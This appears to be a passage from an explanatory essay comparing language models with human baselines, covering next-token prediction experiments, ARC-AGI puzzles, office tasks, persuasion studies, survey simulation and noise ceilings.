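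Participants may also not try very hard. If attentive people get a question with two options right 90% of the time but one participant in ten clicks at random, the recorded score is 86%, and a model that imitates the data perfectly copies the careless clicks along with the real mistakes. Attention checks like those in *GAIN* catch some of this, but they can't make people care about imaginary invoices as much as about their own employer's. Cunningham describes a study that compared GPT-4 with people recruited online, who were paid £2 for a 13-minute task of thinking of creative uses for objects such as a rope or a box. GPT-4's ideas scored about one standard deviation above the average person's, but the gap was smaller when the comparison used only each person's best idea. The comparison between people and a model can thus depend on whether researchers count every attempt or only the best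 one.

A model trained on paid demonstrations can also pick up the habits of the few people who wrote them. If 40 contractors write 13,000 answers, each writes 325 on average, so one person's favourite phrase or mistaken belief can appear hundreds of times. Millions of web authors make many more kinds of mistake, but no single author has as much influence over the model.

### What found text supplies

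People write things on the web that no researcher would think to ask for or could afford to buy. An engineer may spend three years on a manual, and a patient may describe a disease that affects a few hundred people, because the subject matters to them. People given a half-hour task can't put in that much effort, and a sample of 1,000 adults may not include anyone who knows the subject.

The Centaur experiments give some idea of how much this breadth helps. Llama had no special training on psychology experiments, yet its loss of 0.58 on new participants was close to the 0.56 of models psychologists had designed for those tasks. When the number of slot machines changed, Llama did far better than the specialised model. Although few people write down which slot machine they picked, Llama had evidently learned a good deal from web text about how people make choices.

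Oh and Gobet's results separate the effects of the two kinds of data more clearly. On experiments from Psych-101, training on the transcripts mattered about ten times as much as model size, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the larger models did much better. All 14 models trained on the transcripts beat the best model without that training on the Psych-101 experiments, but only three did on the others. Even small models learned from the transcripts how people behave in particular experiments, but a larger model's better grasp of ordinary text usually helped more with unfamiliar ones.

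## How language models compare with people in measurements

Base models are trained only to predict text, and even small ones do it better than people. Nearly all recent comparisons on other tasks use post-trained systems, so they are poor evidence of what text prediction alone can achieve.

### Guessing the next token

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research paid 60 people $30 an hour to predict text from random web pages. The participants were its own staff and advisers and members of a Facebook group. They read part of a page and guessed one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters, beat every participant.

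Practice hardly helped. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32%. But five hours is very little practice compared with the years of training that Go players had before they lost to computers.

Players also struggled with where tokens begin and end. They came much closer to the models on tokens that are whole words, which make up 62% of the dataset. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the smaller gap was due to token boundaries, because leaving out the other tokens also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

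A guess at the most likely token doesn't show the other probabilities, which also affect the loss. A second experiment therefore estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In the example about Australia's capital, the perfect model has a perplexity of 1.8 and the worse model has a perplexity of 2.2.

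Nobody can write down probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens that GPT-2 uses. The 54 players in this experiment compared two tokens at a time, the real next token and one drawn from GPT-2 small, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Ratios like these are enough to recover a probability. If someone thinks "Canberra" is four times as likely as "Sydney" and eight times as likely as "Melbourne", the three have weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.125, so "Canberra" has a probability of 1/1.375, or 73%. In general, if *h* is the player's probability and *y* the real next token:

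*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)]

The sum covers every possible token *x*. The researchers estimated the sum from the few tokens GPT-2 small drew for each passage, giving more weight to tokens the model rarely draws.

By this estimate, people predicted text worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. It covers only 120 passages and assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind. Players had to choose from 11 settings between 1% and 99%, so they could not rate one token a thousand times more likely than another, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Someone with an excellent sense of language who is bad at stating probabilities would do poorly. The small number of sampled tokens causes an error in the other direction, making every predictor look better than it is. The paper still concludes that people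 are worse than even small models by both measures, although its method does not measure human perplexity precisely.

People sometimes cite a much better figure for human prediction, from an experiment Claude Shannon published in 1951. He estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which is a perplexity of about 7 to 60 for tokens of 4.5 characters. Mahoney's pass mark of 1.3 bits is at the top of this range.

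But Shannon was using people's guesses to estimate the irreducible loss of English. His participants guessed each letter until they got it right. He then counted how often the first guess was right, how often the second was, and so on, and used these counts to calculate limits on the loss of an ideal predictor. The participants only had to put letters in order of likelihood, and Shannon supplied the probabilities afterwards, whereas Redwood's players had to supply their own. In 1978, Cover and King had people bet money on the next letter, which does penalise bad probabilities, and got a higher estimate than Shannon's.

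### Why models predict better than readers

People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times show how well people predict text. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched people's reading times. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) report that this relationship has since reversed, and that newer models predict words that surprise most readers.

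Oh and Linzen give three reasons why language models predict text better than people do. First, models are trained on far more text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Second, models retain more of their training text. Many readers never learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, or have forgotten it, but a model can pick up such a fact from a few exposures and keep it. Third, models have better short-term memory. A language model has access to every earlier word in its input, so if a passage repeats, it can predict the repetition almost perfectly. People speed up less on the second reading than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

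The evidence for the second reason is mostly correlational. Models predict names like "Tupelo" much better than readers do, and the difference is greater for larger models. Models trained on less text match reading times better, but training on less text changes a model in other ways too.

Superior memory should help with some tasks, such as recalling a birthplace, and much less with others. A model can also predict text better than people do and still write worse. By Redwood's estimate, GPT-2 small out-predicted people who could write far more coherent text. Writing requires only one good continuation, but prediction improves with estimating how likely every plausible one is, including details such as spelling habits and common surnames that don't affect the quality of the text.

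Redwood's players were readers guessing what someone else had written, whereas the argument about a perfect model compares it with the writers, who knew what they meant to say. A model can therefore beat every reader at prediction and still fall well short of the writers, as GPT-2 did. Redwood's result shows that a model trained on human text can exceed human ability on at least one task, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. It doesn't show which other tasks a model will do well.

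### Puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes tests on 407 people from many occupations, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted, though many of those grids were not included in the final test.

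The usual human figure for its successor, ARC-AGI-3, is 100%, but unlike the earlier figure, this is the share of games that people can solve as a group. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reports on 458 members of the public recruited in San Francisco. The foundation revised or dropped games that were too hard and kept only those that at least two participants had finished, which is why the figure is 100%.

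A typical person solves far fewer games. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. If ten people each have a 45% chance of finishing a game, at least two of them will succeed about 98% of the time, so the two figures are compatible. *H-ARC* (2024) reports the same gap for the harder half of the original ARC puzzles. People solved 64.2% on average within three attempts, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

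Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how many actions a player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the number a typical human player took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level. A cap limits the credit for taking fewer actions than *h*, and later levels count for more. The human baseline *h* is based only on people who completed the level.

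In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games by this formula. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because people finished 42% of the games and earned credit for the levels they completed in others.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, on 55 games that the public can't see. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model the game and pass on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.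 At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the second harness.

The Standard harness compares companies more fairly. The second harness may be fairer to the model when comparing it with people, because people don't forget their plans after every move. OpenAI estimated that the average person would score 48% on the public games, and the hidden games are harder, so even 62.7% is probably above the average person's score. Progress was also very fast, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on the test and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real problems often lack.

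### Office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers rated the answers of 41 language models to 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations. GPT-4 had first picked out tasks on which a language model could save people at least 10% of their time. The raters had experience of the work and judged how a manager would see each answer.

| Quality of the answer, without any edits | Share of answers |
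|---|---|
| At least good enough to use | 60.0% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

These figures pool old and new models. The best models of mid-2024 produced usable answers to about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the best models of mid-2025 did so for more than 70%. Making a task ten times as long lowered the share of usable answers by only about 6.6 percentage points. Success varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

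No one did the same tasks for comparison, so the raters had to imagine the "average worker." A manager wouldn't accept every first draft from a human worker either. The models' 60% would be four-fifths of the human rate if managers accepted 75% of workers' drafts, and equal to it if they accepted 60%. *GDPval* avoids this problem by having judges compare the models' work with work that professionals produced. In both studies, the human standard is someone who does the job for a living. An average adult would do much worse at drafting a contract or a maintenance schedule.

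### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people at persuasion. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

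| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of British online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first row comes closest to a comparison with the average adult. The debaters had good reason to try hard, with cash prizes of up to £1,000, paid research time and a vote on which proposals to argue for. Four of them had been world champions. In coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect above the models' average.

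Much of the models' lead came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the model to about the debaters' reply length and speed, it moved opinions no further than the coached debaters. It was still about twice as persuasive as the representative sample. In a separate study, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The canvassers also had to work by text, which may not suit people used to talking to donors.

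### Evidence from base models

These results contradict claims that no trained model can exceed the average human. They do not contradict the narrower claim about a perfect model, because post-training had moved the tested systems away from matching human text, and Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models which persuasive strategy to use. For the same reasons, a failure by Astra would not have supported the narrower claim.

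A proper test would sample a base model at temperature 1 and compare its results on a task with those of the people who wrote its training text. The chess study comes closest, because the researchers knew the ratings of everyone whose games they used. For web text, nobody knows how well the writers would score.

Few comparisons of recent base models with people exist, because developers mostly report results for finished products. In an older test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3, trained only to predict text, answered exam questions better than a group of ordinary people recruited on Mechanical Turk. But the researchers counted the option to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer, as if sampling at a temperature near 0. It would probably have scored lower at temperature 1.

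### Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

A perfect model would match people's average score and also their mistakes and disagreements. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on this in *SimBench*, which combines 20 collections of survey and experiment data from more than 130 countries. The data include moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questions and factual questions that people often get wrong. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each option.

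To measure the error, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the true and predicted shares. With *P* for the human shares, *Q* for the model's and *U* for an equal split among the options:

score = 100 × (1 − distance(*P*, *Q*) / distance(*P*, *U*))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and an equal split scores 0. In the example about Australia's capital, people's answers are 80, 15 and 5%, so an equal split is off by 0.47. The worse model, with 50, 40 and 10%, is off by 0.30 and scores 36. A model that always answers "Canberra" is off by only 0.20 and scores 57. When people agree this much, always giving the most common answer imitates them fairly well. When they split 40, 35 and 25%, always giving the most common answer is off by 0.60, while an equal split is off by 0.08. Such questions could produce very large negative scores, so Hu and colleagues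 divided by the average distance for the whole collection.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. The best base model, Olmo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 15.90. Ten models did worse than an equal split. The study's newest models date from the first half of 2025.

The researchers measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used the probabilities of the answer letters, which are also how often the model would give each answer at temperature 1. They asked post-trained models to state percentages instead, because this gave better results. A post-trained model can therefore score well by describing a group accurately, even if its own answers are very different from the group's. The 15.90 is more relevant to the claim about a perfect model, and it is low. However, it is not a clean test of that claim, because the people surveyed are not the people who wrote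 Olmo's training text.

Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and base models did better on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to better understanding of instructions, and the loss to training that rewards a single best answer. Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, improved on its base model less than ordinary post-training did, but kept more of the variety in people's answers. Letting models reason for longer gave no meaningful benefit.

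An early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, found that some models simulate people who are too accurate. The study had models play many different people in classic experiments. One tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle of many people's guesses is often close to the truth. People's guesses for the melting point of aluminium differ by hundreds of degrees, but larger models, and those with more post-training, tended to give the right answer whoever they were supposed to be. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". Those models are long out of date, but in Binz and colleagues' results from 2026, post-trained models also sometimes answered correctly where people made mistakes.

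A hyper-accurate model fails to imitate people, and an ideal judge would catch this. Hyper-accuracy also shows that a real model trained on human text can give correct answers that most people can't.

### Noise ceilings and weak baselines

People may answer the same survey question differently when asked again, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) measured it for simulations of 1,052 Americans by having the participants retake the same tests after two weeks. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that gets 68% right has reached 85% of the ceiling.

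A model can still exceed a ceiling set by a person's own consistency. Suppose someone randomly answers "yes" nine times out of ten. Two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that copies their probabilities also matches them 82% of the time, but one that always says "yes" matches them 90%. Low temperature beats the person's consistency for the same reason that it beats an author's average. A score above the ceiling would then mean that the model was not behaving like the person.

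Tests with right and wrong answers also have noise ceilings if people wrote the answer key. In 2020 the NLP researcher who debated Finnveden made this point about SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which a fine-tuned model had almost reached the human baseline. Many of its questions are ambiguous, and the people who labelled them had no practical purpose to guide their choice. The human score therefore reflects how ambiguous the questions are as much as how well people understand language.

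Suppose 80 of a test's 100 questions are clear, and the other 20 each have two reasonable answers, one of which is listed at random in the answer key. A careful person scores 90 on average. So does a model that gets the clear questions right and guesses between the two answers on the rest, although in real work the person would find out which reading mattered and why, while the model might keep guessing. A model that scores 97 has probably learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. The researcher concluded that matching people on such a test shows that the people were unreliable at it, and gives no assurance that the model is reliable.

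The researcher suggested two stricter kinds of test. A contrast set changes a question slightly so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes too. Adversarial testing searches for questions that people agree on but the model gets wrong. Finnveden thought the second kind was too strict because people and models have different weaknesses. By the time nobody could find such a question, he argued, models would be far better than people at most things. Chess programs beat the best players in the 1990s, but for years afterwards a person and a program together could beat a program alone, so requiring programs to be better in every position would have dated their victory decades too late.

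Finnveden's objection is convincing for predicting when models will be able to do most jobs, but the strict test is the right one for the claim about a perfect model. Adversarial testers, like the ideal judge, look for any difference between the model and people. They would find none in a perfect model, at least on the kinds of text it had learned from. Astra would easily fail such a test, because anyone comparing its moves in ARC-AGI-3 with those of ARC Prize's volunteers could tell them apart by how seldom Astra got stuck.
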